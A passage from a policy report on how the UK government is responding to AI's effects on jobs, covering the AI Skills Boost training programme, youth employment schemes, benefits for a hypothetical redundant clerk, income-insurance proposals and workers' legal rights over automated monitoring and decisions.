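Keir Starmer launched the programme in June 2025 with a target of 7.5 million workers, about a fifth of the workforce. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Barclays and BT, agreed to provide free training materials. After the NHS and several business groups joined, Liz Kendall raised the target in January 2026 to 10 million workers, including at least 2 million in small and medium-sized firms. In its press release, *Free AI training for all*, DSIT called this the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University. A note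 at the end bases the claim on the 10 million workers AI Skills Boost aims to reach, compared with about 2 million people who hold Open University degrees, although a degree takes years and the shortest AI course takes under 20 minutes.

### How a worker earns the badge

Training starts at the AI Skills Hub, a website that PwC UK designed with Innovate UK, the public innovation agency (PwC UK, 2026). Workers open an account and choose from almost 600 courses, many of them on the providers' own sites. The catalogue includes 14 free foundation courses that lead to a government-backed badge. The free training ranges from 20-minute introductions to nine-hour modules, according to *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* (McCann, 2026).

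Skills England checked the 14 courses against a benchmark of what people need in order to use simple AI tools at work. Its chair, Phil Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*, lists four main skills:

- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- writing prompts and adjusting the settings of generative AI tools
- using simple AI dashboards to interpret trends in data
- automating routine tasks.

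Anyone who completes one of the courses receives a virtual badge to put on a CV or social media. Smith says the badge confirms that the holder has learned all the foundation skills, which seems a lot to learn in 20 minutes. He describes it as a reward for finishing a course, not for passing a test, so an employer who sees it knows that the applicant has taken some training but not whether she would notice a chatbot's mistake.

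The accounts clerk might still learn to draft payment reminders and the monthly debtors' report more quickly, and to check the results. The course would not teach her to run the wholesaler's new invoice system or qualify her for another occupation.

### A million courses are not a million people

By January 2026, the companies had reported 1,001,147 completed courses. Someone who took three courses is counted three times. According to DSIT's explainer, *AI Skills Boost* (2026), the total includes advanced training in data science, courses the companies gave their own employees, and the government's One Big Thing training initiative. DSIT would not publish figures for each company or course, citing commercial sensitivity.

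The total had passed 1.7 million courses by June, according to *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, up about 700,000 in a little over four months, or roughly 160,000 a month. At that pace, the companies would reach 10 million courses in late 2030. But if the average learner took two courses, the programme would have reached only 5 million people.

The hub had far fewer users. It had 55,952 registered learners on 19 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 65,965 on 24 April, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even if all 65,965 learners had finished ten courses each, they would account for well under half of the June total. Most of the training must therefore happen elsewhere, probably on the companies' own platforms and in their offices.

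Ministers have not said how many people that training has reached. In May an MP asked how many people had taken courses through the hub and how many courses it had delivered. DSIT answered neither question, giving instead the number of registered learners and the total for the whole programme. In March a peer asked what proportion of the hub's users came from groups with poor access to digital technology. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave no figure, although one of the programme's stated aims is to direct support to the workers who need it most.

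### What the £27 million pays for

The £27 million of funding that DSIT announced alongside the new target in January is for TechLocal, not AI Skills Boost. TechLocal is a four-year scheme that helps employers fill or create up to 1,000 tech jobs and pays for new courses, graduate traineeships and work experience.

The public cost of AI Skills Boost is harder to determine because companies pay for much of the training. The clearest figure is the £4 million contract for the hub, or 40p for each of the 10 million workers and about £61 for each learner registered by late April. Critics have put the cost of building the website at £4.1 million. According to Parallel Parliament, the £4 million covers maintenance, research, outreach and support for businesses as well as the website.

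An online course costs almost nothing for each extra learner, so a low cost per person is not a fault in itself. But it shows how little of the programme could be retraining. If several months of teaching for a new occupation cost £2,000 a person, which is probably a low estimate, the hub's £4 million would pay for 2,000 people.

### TechFirst and the package of June 2026

TechFirst, the £187 million programme that includes TechLocal, is mainly for young people. The government set out the programme's four parts in June 2025 in *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*.

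| Part of TechFirst | Money | Who it was meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| TechYouth | £24 million | 1 million secondary school pupils over three years |
| TechGrad | £96.8 million | 1,000 undergraduates a year, plus 100 research master's places and 100 AI scholarships |
| TechExpert | £48.4 million | 500 PhD students, with up to £10,000 extra each |
| TechLocal | £18 million | Regional innovators and small firms developing products or adopting AI |

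More than three-quarters of the money was for university students. An undergraduate on the scheme receives £4,000 for each year of the degree and the offer of summer placements. A pupil gets activities worth £24 on average, which might pay for a visit from a local tech employer and some time on a learning website. This is a sensible way to find future AI researchers and engineers, so it mostly serves the competitiveness aim, and it does much less for 18-year-olds who had hoped to start work as clerks.

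TechLocal later grew to £27 million and took on a new focus on jobs, which moved the programme a little towards preparing people for work. The programme's total stayed at £187 million, so the extra £9 million presumably came from its other parts.

In June 2026, at its AI Adoption Summit, the government announced a further package of more than £200 million. Ministers presented it as help for both businesses and workers, but most of the itemised money was for businesses:

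- £100 million to expand Bridge AI, which matches British companies with British suppliers of AI and helps them with skills and assurance
- £53 million for other work on adoption and innovation, including more places like Barnsley's Tech Town and £4 million for the Spärck AI scholarships, which support master's students
- £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, to help local firms adopt AI and train local workers.

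With five zones, these items add up to £178 million. DSIT had already listed the money for the zones in January's review of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Only the £4 million for scholarships was reserved entirely for individual learners, and it would pay for up to 50 industry placements for some of the country's strongest students. Other workers might get training through Bridge AI or a growth zone, but only if they lived in the right place or their employer took part.

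The package also included a prize for organisations that use AI to create jobs or help their workers adapt. The prize could give good employers some publicity, but it is unlikely to change the plans of a firm that wants to cut its wage bill.

### Courses from the companies that sell the tools

Ten researchers and campaigners made the broadest criticism of the programme in the Computer Weekly article *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*. They said large American organisations supplied all 14 foundation courses and used them to promote their own products. Despite the "AI maker" slogan, the government's main training offer would teach millions of people to use other countries' tools.

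Five of the ten made a related argument in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). They wanted courses to explain people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI, and when not to use it. A clerk whose manager is about to introduce monitoring software may need that advice more than help with prompts. The Skills England benchmark covers the risks of AI, so the foundation courses should be more than advertising, but a company that sells AI tools has little reason to teach people when not to use them.

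The companies' commercial interest became clearer on 1 December 2026, when ministers announced a partnership with 17 technology and finance firms to help small businesses. Intuit is offering 15,000 small businesses a free training module, "More with AI", and 75% off its QuickBooks accounting software for a year. Its competitor Xero is offering 95% off for six months, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026). These could be good deals for the wholesaler, and training on a product is useful to a firm that has chosen it. But neither company is likely to tell him if the other's software would suit him better, or what he will pay once the discount ends.

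Skills England had benchmarked only the 14 foundation courses, so quality control was weaker for the other 580 or so. The critics in Computer Weekly said some courses were ten years old, some no longer existed, and one misrepresented British intellectual property law. The creators of that course said nobody had consulted them before linking to their material. These complaints date from the hub's first weeks, so PwC may have since removed the worst examples.

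About 60% of the courses in the catalogue also charged a fee, according to *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* (Patel, 2026). Only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon did. DSIT's promise of free training was accurate for the foundation courses, but Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel that users met requests for payment within a few clicks. She also found the site hard to navigate, which matters most for people who are not confident online.

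The government defended the programme mainly on its speed. Phil Smith said Skills England had worked rapidly with technology firms to choose courses of the quality that businesses needed immediately. Employers' groups were mostly supportive. Tina McKenzie of the Federation of Small Businesses said that 46% of small firms lacked the skills or knowledge to use AI well, and that the partnership would help them. Euan Blair, whose company Multiverse sells training, called AI upskilling "the best possible insurance policy" against automation. However, the programme offers no extra help to workers who lose their jobs.

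The union leader Mike Clancy gave the scheme more qualified support. He wanted workers to have a real say in how employers use AI. He also wanted a national workforce plan, so that cuts to junior posts now would not cause a shortage of experienced staff later.

### Three minutes on a web page

Britain tried something similar during the pandemic. In 2020 the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on the "skills toolkits", a website that directed people to free digital and numeracy courses. According to Patel, the published figures counted some website hits as registrations, and counted some people as having completed a course after they had looked at a resource for three minutes. These unreliable figures misled Parliament about the scheme's success. The Office for Statistics Regulation raised concerns, and the department paused publication. The site closed after two years.

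TechUK's *Turning our AI skills ambition into action* was more positive about the scheme, calling the toolkit successful and saying that techUK had long urged the government to build on it. Both views could be partly right, since a website may help its users even if its managers exaggerate how many it has.

The totals for AI Skills Boost come from the companies' own calculations. There is no evidence that they count three-minute visits as completed courses, but outsiders cannot check the totals because DSIT withholds the breakdown. The government could fix this without revealing any company's figures by publishing how many different people have earned the badge, broken down by age, region and whether they had a job.

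### Who gains from adult training?

DSIT estimates that training 10 million workers could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. It assumes that training raises each worker's output, which averages about £77,000 a year, by 1%. A course that might last 20 minutes would therefore add about £770 a year per person. DSIT called the assumption cautious and the result highly uncertain. It also cited IMF research that British workers with AI skills earn 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation, but those workers may have much deeper skills than a foundation course provides.

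Evaluations of earlier training schemes suggest expecting less from this one. From 2002, Britain's Employer Training Pilots offered employers free or subsidised training for low-skilled staff and compensated them for the lost working time. *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011) found no statistically significant effect on the amount of training. Many employers probably used the money for training they would have provided anyway. The AI Skills Boost total has the same problem, because BT and Microsoft would surely have taught many of their own employees to use AI without a government target.

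*Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2012) describes a Swiss experiment that gave course vouchers to randomly chosen individuals. A year later, the extra education had produced no significant average effect on earnings or employment. People with little education were the most likely to benefit but the least likely to use a voucher. A website open to every adult could easily have the same weakness.

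AI courses might do better than these older schemes, because people can use a chatbot at work the same afternoon. But working faster does not necessarily make someone's job safer. If one of the wholesaler's five clerks learns to use AI well, she may be among the three he keeps, but she loses that advantage if all five learn.

Retraining for people out of work has a better record, though the gains take time. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. Training tended to do little for employment in the short run, partly because trainees were studying instead of looking for work, but the gains grew over the next two or three years. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) followed people in Washington State who had lost established jobs. The equivalent of a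 year at college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women, with larger gains from technical subjects. That study was not a randomised experiment, and a year at college is very different from a short online course.

AI Skills Boost therefore mainly serves workers whose employers are starting to use AI. It could make adoption faster and somewhat safer, which is worth the price. Unemployed adults can take the courses too, but a badge that millions of others hold is unlikely to get them hired.

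Some of the government's smaller schemes go further. In November 2026 the government gave four projects in Barnsley just over £800,000 in total. One will train 140 people, mostly aged 40 or over, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, using each company's own documents. Another will work with 100 residents, including women returning to work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). A separate scheme in Barnsley combines six months of training with paid work placements. These projects reach people a national website would probably miss, and they are small enough to evaluate properly.

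DSIT planned to evaluate the national hub using data on its use, surveys of whether people's skills and job prospects had improved, and measures of productivity. Surveys alone will not show whether the training worked, because confident and ambitious workers are more likely to sign up. A better test would give randomly chosen small firms extra help with the courses a year before other small firms, then use tax records to compare pay and employment between the two groups' workers.

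Proper retraining for everyone who might need it would cost far more than the hub, but it would not be unaffordable. In the Tony Blair Institute's most likely scenario, retraining everyone made redundant in the peak year at £2,000 each would cost about £200 million, roughly the size of the June package, excluding their rent while they studied.

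## Entry-level jobs and support for people who lose work

Retraining is of limited use to people who lose their jobs and have no income while they study, or to young people who cannot find a first job. In 2026 ministers concentrated on young people, launching or expanding subsidised jobs, work placements and a partnership on junior roles. They introduced no new scheme specifically for mid-career workers who lose their jobs, though the benefits these workers could claim rose in April, as they do every year.

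### First jobs for young people

The American and French studies suggest that AI reduces the hiring of beginners before it causes many redundancies, so starting with young people is reasonable. Five schemes matter most.

| Scheme | Who can benefit | Places | Public money | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs Guarantee | People aged 18 to 24 who have claimed Universal Credit and looked for work for 18 months (12 from April 2027) | 90,000 by March 2029 | Part of a £2.5 billion youth programme | Hundreds in work |
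| AI placements in the North East | People aged 18 to 24 who are out of work and education | No figure announced | Through the Jobs Guarantee | Starts in early 2027 |
| AI bootcamps in the North West | School-leavers at risk of unemployment after their GCSEs | No figure announced | No figure announced | Pilot due to start in summer 2026 |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | Employers that want to redesign junior jobs | None; it offers advice | £20 million | First report due in autumn 2026 |
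| Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan | People seeking a first job in technology | About 20,000 jobs a year | No sum in the plan's summary | More than 10,000 work-experience and learning places pledged over three years |

Under the Jobs Guarantee, the government pays the full cost of employing a young person for six months, at the minimum wage and for up to 25 hours a week. The scheme originally covered people aged 18 to 21. Raising the upper age limit to 24 added more than 35,000 jobs, according to Cogent Skills' *Government announces youth employment drive and apprenticeship reforms*. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government's Jobs Guarantee turns promise into paycheques for young people* (2026) reports that the first recruits started administrative, retail and warehouse jobs at Boots in August 2026.

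By mid-November "hundreds" of people had started work in six pilot areas, and more than 400 employers had backed the scheme (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026, *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job*). The scheme opened to the rest of Great Britain at the end of that month. It must place about 3,200 people a month to reach 90,000 by March 2029. People recruited in August will not finish their six months until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how many will keep a job once the subsidy ends.

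The scheme was designed to address long-term unemployment, not a shortage of junior office jobs. A school-leaver who would once have joined the wholesaler as a clerk, but who claimed Universal Credit in September 2026 and found no work, would qualify a year later. If he took a steady job in a bar, he would not qualify, although he would be no closer to a career in accounts. Ministers have shortened the wait for some people. From April 2027, care leavers can join on the first day of their claim, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Care leavers to be fast-tracked into work through guaranteed jobs scheme* (2026), and young people who receive the health element of Universal Credit can volunteer.

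The two AI pilots address the problem more directly. In the North East, Accenture, Microsoft and Sage will give unemployed young people at least six months of work with on-the-job training in AI. The North West bootcamps cover five areas in Lancashire and Greater Manchester, and everyone who completes one is promised a paid apprenticeship with an employer such as BAE Systems, JD Sports or a local council. The apprenticeship makes the bootcamp more valuable than a course that only awards a badge. If the pilot works, the government plans to extend it across England in the 2027–28 academic year.

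Ministers announced both pilots and the Early Careers Jobs Alliance in June 2026 in *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*. The alliance's co-chairs are the union leader Mike Clancy and Katie Gallagher, who runs the industry body Manchester Digital. It will map how junior work is changing and show firms how to redesign jobs without removing entry-level roles. For example, a wholesaler might use software to match invoices and have a trainee check the exceptions, who would learn to spot suspect payments.

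The alliance is starting with digital firms and should later cover all eight sectors in the government's Industrial Strategy. Those sectors include finance and professional services but not wholesaling, so this employer could wait a long time for advice. The alliance does not appear to have published its first report by early December.

### The Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan*, published on 21 October 2026, projects that employers in priority sectors will need to fill about 800,000 digital and technology roles over ten years. Ministers want about 200,000 of them to be entry-level, including apprenticeships. They also intend to combine work experience, technical placements, apprenticeships and the schools programme TechFirst in a "Skills Deal" for employers.

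The strength of the promise is unclear. The plan's summary says that government and employers "commit to" around 20,000 entry-level jobs a year. The press release published the same day, *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026), describes the number as an "aim", and ministers are still asking more employers to offer roles. Eight named companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Arm, have backed a smaller number, 10,000 opportunities over three years. EconoTimes' *UK TechFirst Partners Pledge More Than 10,000 Youth Opportunities* (2026) points out that this total mixes work experience, placements and learning, with no breakdown, so it includes opportunities that are useful but are not jobs.

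Even 20,000 real jobs a year would be enough for only about 2% of the nearly one million young people who are out of work and education. Technology firms already hire beginners, so the target means little until ministers say how many those firms hire now. If the current figure were 18,000 a year, the plan would add 2,000 jobs.

On 17 November the government accepted the core principles of a review of youth unemployment by Alan Milburn, a former health secretary. It proposes to connect every young person who is out of work and education with a job, a course or other help. EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026) reports that full plans are due in a White Paper in 2027.

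### What a redundant clerk would receive

Suppose the wholesaler makes one of his five clerks redundant in autumn 2026. She is 45, single and without children, and owns her home. She earns £26,000 a year, or £500 a week, and takes home about £1,850 a month before pension contributions. She has worked there for ten years, four of them since she turned 41, and has £5,000 in savings.

Her employer owes her statutory redundancy pay. Which?'s *How to calculate your redundancy pay* gives the formula: one and a half weeks' pay for each full year worked from the age of 41, one week's pay for each year between 22 and 40, and half a week's pay for each year under 22. She gets six weeks' pay for her last four years and another six weeks' pay for the six years before that, a total of £6,000. The payment is tax-free, and the limits in Acas' *Redundancy pay* (£751 a week, 20 years of service and £22,530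 in total) do not affect her. A colleague with less than two years' service would get no statutory redundancy pay.

She can then claim new style jobseeker's allowance, which pays £95.55 a week, or £414 a month, for up to six months. Entitlement depends on her past National Insurance contributions, not on her savings or a partner's income (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2025). The allowance is a flat rate, so it does not vary with her previous salary.

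Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, pays a single person of her age £424.90 a month. It takes savings into account, including any remaining redundancy pay. According to *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*, the first £6,000 has no effect. Each further £250, or part of it, reduces the payment by £4.35 a month, and anyone with more than £16,000 gets nothing. Jobseeker's allowance reduces Universal Credit pound for pound, so she cannot add the two together.

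The table shows her entitlement for a full month, ignoring any waiting days at the start of a claim.

| Savings in that month, including redundancy pay | Month one | Share of take-home pay | Month seven | Share of take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 or less | £425 | 23% | £425 | 23% |
| £11,000 | £414 | 22% | £338 | 18% |
| More than £16,000 | £414 | 22% | Nothing | 0% |

The clerk has £11,000 after her redundancy payment, which puts her in the middle row at first. If she spends £1,400 a month, she will have about £5,100 left after six months. She will then qualify for the full £425 of Universal Credit, and benefits will replace 23% of her take-home pay in month seven, compared with 22% in month one. Her savings will run out before she has been unemployed for a year.

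Redundancy pay makes the early months much easier than those percentages suggest. Together with six months of jobseeker's allowance, it gives her about £8,500, or 76% of her usual take-home pay for that period. If she found a similar job within three months, she would come out ahead. The system therefore works fairly well for people with long service who find work quickly, but badly for recent recruits and people who stay unemployed.

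Housing and family circumstances change the result. If the clerk had savings below £6,000 and Universal Credit covered her full rent of £600 a month, she could receive £1,025 in month seven, or 55% of her former pay, but most of that would go on rent. If she owned her home and lived with a partner who took home more than about £1,200 a month, the couple would get no Universal Credit, and her own income would fall to zero when her jobseeker's allowance ended.

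Middle-income households tend to lose a larger share of their income than poorer ones when a worker loses a job. The Resolution Foundation's *From safety net to springboard* (2023) estimated how family incomes would change if one worker lost a job in 2022–23. In the poorest households, a typical worker's family would keep 71% of its income. Just above the middle of the income distribution, it would keep 51%, and three in ten workers' families would keep less than 41%. Many office workers whose jobs are exposed to AI probably live in middle-income households like these.

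### Help with retraining at 45

In August the Labour MP Afzal Khan asked DWP how it was reducing the risk that AI would displace workers. Andrew Western's reply in September listed much the same research, training and youth schemes as his answer in November. The clerk is two decades too old for TechFirst and the AI placements. She could take a free online course in using AI, see an adviser at the jobcentre, and apply for an apprenticeship, competing with younger people whose training the state pays for in full.

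The government is also restoring the Union Learning Fund in England, which will provide £15 million a year for workplace courses that unions help to arrange. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor backs young people into work by supporting jobs* (2026), the fund used to provide 180,000 learning opportunities a year. If it provided that many again, the new money would come to about £83 for each, which might pay for a short course in spreadsheets. The fund reaches workers mainly through their employers, so most would have to use it before they lost their jobs.

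People on jobseeker's allowance must be actively looking for work, which makes it difficult to take a longer course. Leaving a threatened job early is even harder. Carsten Jung of IPPR told Vickers that if you quit to retrain, you "lose all your income" and must live on savings or on benefits that are very low by international standards. A clerk who can see a year ahead that software will replace her might still do best to wait for her redundancy payment.

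### Proposals to replace more lost income

The government's own proposal is to merge the contributory benefits for unemployed and sick people into a single benefit, unemployment insurance, paid at the higher sickness rate for a limited time. At 2026–27 rates that would be £145.90 a week. The clerk would get £632 a month, or 34% of her take-home pay, but the amount would still not depend on her former wage.

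Ministers consulted on how long the new benefit should last, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unemployment Insurance* (2025). In June 2026 Baroness Sherlock, a DWP minister, said the government would publish information about its impact "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Pathways to Work*). The main objection is to the time limit for sick and disabled people, most of whom can now claim the contributory sickness benefit indefinitely. Citizens Advice's *How to balance fairness and effectiveness in Unemployment Insurance* recommends longer awards and protection for existing claimants. The Treasury might resist because the new benefit could save billions, according to the title of the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Government's proposed unemployment insurance benefit could save billions* (2025). Much of the saving would presumably come from the time limit, so removing it for sick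 people would make the reform far more expensive.

**Insurance linked to past pay.** The Resolution Foundation proposed paying 65% of a worker's previous wage, up to a cap, initially for about three months. The clerk would get £1,408 a month before any tax, more than three times her jobseeker's allowance. In *Britain needs to help workers take more risks and find better jobs*, the think tank put the cost at £450 million. An earlier version, paying 80% of the previous wage, would have cost £900 million a year for three months' cover or £1.7 billion for six, according to Law360's *Replace Universal Credit With Earnings Insurance, Study Says*.

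The scheme would cost more in a crisis. With unemployment as high as in 2009, three months' cover under the earlier version would have cost £3.3 billion. AI would have to cause heavy job losses to have a similar effect. If the roughly 100,000 people made redundant in the Tony Blair Institute's peak year all earned what the clerk earns, paying them 65% of their wages for three months would cost about £420 million. A more serious weakness than cost is that three months is too short for someone who has to change occupation.

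**Wage insurance.** OpenAI suggested topping up the pay of people who move to lower-paid jobs, but its suggestion was for the United States, and there does not appear to be a costed British proposal. If the clerk took a job at £450 a week, close to the minimum wage for full-time hours, and the state paid half of the £50 drop in her weekly pay, she would get £25 a week, or £1,300 a year. The minimum wage already limits how far a clerk's pay can fall, so the scheme would do more for an accountant whose salary drops from £50,000 to £30,000. The scheme might also let employers offer lower pay, knowing that the state would make up part of the loss.

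**Paid retraining.** IPPR wants the state to support people while they move into new work. Teaching 100,000 redundant workers on a six-month course would cost £200 million. Paying them 65% of the clerk's wage during the course would add about £845 million, minus the benefits they would otherwise have claimed. At that cost, ministers would want evidence that the courses led to jobs. Carl-Benedikt Frey told the Business and Trade Committee that when AI changes a job, firms may hire new people with the right skills instead of retraining existing staff. Paid training is safest when an employer has agreed in advance to interview or hire the trainees.

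**Support that expands quickly.** Powell's "timing trap" and OpenAI's automatic thresholds both support preparing help before it is needed. A simple version would extend jobseeker's allowance from six months to twelve once a trigger was met. That would cost up to £2,500 a person, or about £250 million for 100,000 people. The Treasury set up the pandemic furlough scheme within weeks. But furlough preserved jobs that would come back when shops and restaurants reopened, whereas software would still be doing the invoice clerk's work. A false alarm could also commit ministers to spending they would find hard to withdraw.

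**A basic income**, paid regularly to everyone whether or not they work, would reach people who don't qualify for other schemes. eWeek's *Universal Basic Income Could Help Cushion UK Workers From AI Job Losses* (2026) reports that Jason Stockwood, the investment minister, raised the idea in January 2026 as a way to protect workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Paying roughly 40 million working-age adults the same as jobseeker's allowance would cost about £200 billion a year before savings on other benefits. The clerk would get no more than she can claim now, but the payments would continue after six months. A basic income is hard to justify at present because nearly all the money would go to people who have not lost their jobs.

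Any of these measures would need funding. The Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan suggested to Vickers that firms should pay a tax equivalent to National Insurance for each AI agent that takes over work from people. Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, had dismissed the idea, arguing that robots are not employees. Duncan-Jordan's concern about lost revenue is sound, but the tax would be difficult to run. For example, the wholesaler's invoice software could count as one agent, four or none, depending on how its maker packaged it.

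### London's AI and Jobs Taskforce

The Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, set up the AI and Jobs Taskforce in 2026, led by Baroness Lane-Fox. Its members came from unions, business and research bodies. GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) describes evidence from employer surveys, roundtables and conversations with Londoners. In July the taskforce concluded that an AI "jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable. Lane-Fox thought a slow decline in entry-level jobs and career prospects was more likely than a sudden shock.

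According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026), just over half of London's employment is in occupations with relatively high exposure to AI but an above-average capacity to adapt. About 600,000 more Londoners work in exposed occupations with a lower capacity to adapt. They are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are disproportionately women and tend to earn less than the London average.

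Khan accepted three recommendations. London will create an early-warning system that combines labour market data with information from employers, a partnership for employers and workers to redesign jobs, and a "Future Ready Guarantee" for young people and employers to design new roles. The early-warning system resembles the detection part of a trigger, but the announcement does not say what London would do for clerks once it detected a problem.

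None of the £30 million is reserved for the 600,000 workers whom the taskforce identified as most vulnerable. Of the total, £12 million is to help small and medium-sized firms use AI. Most of the other £18 million will support about 6,000 young people who are out of work and education, at roughly £1,750 each, and pay for careers advice in schools and colleges. Khan also promised more AI training for Londoners generally.

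Part of the reason is that a mayor cannot change benefits or tax. The taskforce wanted national ministers to give London more freedom over skills spending, test incentives for employers that help staff through the transition, and let the city keep part of the public money it saves by getting people into work. Khan asked Narayan for a meeting. Letting London keep some of the savings is the most promising of these ideas, because it would give the city a reason to help older clerks as well as school-leavers. However, London and the national government would argue over which people would have found work anyway.

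### Is more support necessary yet?

Ministers could reasonably reply that economic growth and existing benefits are enough while AI displaces so few people. Frey told MPs in July that AI was having little visible effect on the labour market outside areas such as translation and coding. Euronews (2026) reported that about 5% of British businesses using AI had cut staff as a direct result, while 28% said they were focusing on retraining. If a quarter of firms use AI, a little over 1% of all firms have cut staff because of it.

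With unemployment at 4.6%, a redundant clerk also has a fair chance of finding work before her redundancy pay runs out. Policies that help firms grow and hire would help her more than a new benefit would, and they would also help the 18-year-old. Generous insurance might slow her return to work, although some people would use the extra time to find a better job.

This argument depends on conditions that could change. In the same Euronews report, 17% of businesses using AI expected it to reduce their workforce during 2026. If many firms in a town cut clerks at once, those clerks would compete for the same few vacancies, and more of them would still be unemployed in month seven. Growth in construction or social care would not help all of them quickly, because a 45-year-old bookkeeper may need months of training for either job.

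Low job displacement from AI is also a weaker argument against unemployment insurance than against basic income. Most of the £450 million for the Resolution Foundation's scheme would go to people who lose work for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI would add to the cost only if it caused more redundancies. The scheme would take time to set up because jobseeker's allowance isn't based on a claimant's former wage. Ministers could start that work now and decide later how generous the payments should be.

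## Workers' rights when employers bring in AI

Rights at work apply while an employer is choosing software, using it to judge staff or deciding which posts to cut, whereas benefits and retraining help people after they lose their jobs. Britain has no employment law specific to AI, so workers depend on older laws about discrimination, personal data and dismissal. These laws give individuals several ways to challenge an unfair decision but give most staff very little say over which AI systems their employer buys.

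### What the law already requires

| Law | What it requires of an employer using AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | No discrimination against staff or job applicants, even if software produced the result | In force |
| UK GDPR, the main data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Clear information about the use of personal data, and safeguards when software alone makes an important decision | In force; the new rules on automated decisions apply from 5 February 2026 |
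| Unfair dismissal law | A fair reason and a fair procedure | Protects employees with two years' service; six months' from 1 January 2027 |
| Redundancy consultation | Talks with staff representatives before 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days | In force; the maximum penalty doubled in April 2026 |

The Employment Rights Act 2025 introduced the shorter qualifying period and the higher penalty. It also gives unions a new right of access to workplaces, and ministers published their plans for this in April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Union Access to the Workplace and TUPE Reform* (2026). Access helps a union recruit members, but it does not oblige an employer to negotiate over software.

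The data protection changes gave employers more freedom to automate decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old law generally prohibited important decisions made entirely by software, with narrow exceptions. The new law generally allows them with safeguards. The employer must give people information about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the outcome. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

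These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a test set out in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. An employer can therefore lawfully either accept that software is making the decision and provide the safeguards, or make sure that a person really decides, as described in Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

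The Information Commissioner's Office examined how more than 30 employers used automated tools in hiring and found that they did not consistently let candidates challenge decisions, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions, though many employers described them as support for human decisions (Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

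Suppose 200 school-leavers apply to the wholesaler for a clerk's job. Software ranks them and he reads only the top 20 applications. Software alone probably rejected the other 180, though he may think he chose the new clerk himself. Those 180 should be able to ask for a human review, but few will do so if nobody tells them how they were ranked.

Employers are still waiting for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to finalise its guidance on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed as "forthcoming" on 13 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was also collecting evidence about AI agents until 20 November for a statutory code, including on who is legally responsible for the data the agents use.

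### From a disciplinary flag to redundancy

A hypothetical insurer has 400 employees, 100 of whom handle claims in one office. It does not recognise a union. In January it installs software that records calls and typing, scores each claims handler and flags the lowest scorers for discipline. In the autumn it decides to cut 20 of the 100 claims posts.

| Step | What staff may know | What they may contest | What they may negotiate |
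|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer installs the software | What data it collects, why, and how the results may affect them | Excessive or unlawful monitoring | Usually nothing |
| The software flags a handler | Her own data, if she asks for it, and whether software alone made any important decision | The accuracy of the flag and any resulting warning | Nothing collectively |
| The insurer dismisses her | The reason for her dismissal | Unfair dismissal if she has enough service; discrimination from her first day | Perhaps a settlement |
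| The insurer proposes 20 redundancies | The reasons, the number of posts and the method of selection | Unfair selection, or a failure to consult | Ways to avoid or reduce the cuts |

At the first step, the insurer must assess the risks to staff's privacy, because continuous monitoring is intrusive. It does not have to agree the design with staff. They could use the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations to request a formal consultation arrangement. The request must come from at least 2% of the workforce, with a minimum of 15 people. Here 2% is only eight people, so 15 would have to make the request. The parties can then spend months negotiating, by which time the software will be running.

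If the software flags a handler whose arthritis slows her typing, she can bring a colleague or union representative to a disciplinary hearing and explain the score. If her manager considers her explanation and has the authority to ignore the flag, a person has probably made the decision. But if he approves every warning the software suggests, she can demand the safeguards for automated decisions. She may also have a claim for disability discrimination, and the insurer cannot avoid that claim by blaming the software's supplier.

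She will find it hard to prove what happened, because she may not know how the software weighs typing speed against the quality of her work, and her manager may not either. She would also have to take complaints to separate bodies, with misuse of her data going to the data protection regulator or the ordinary courts, and dismissal or discrimination going to an employment tribunal.

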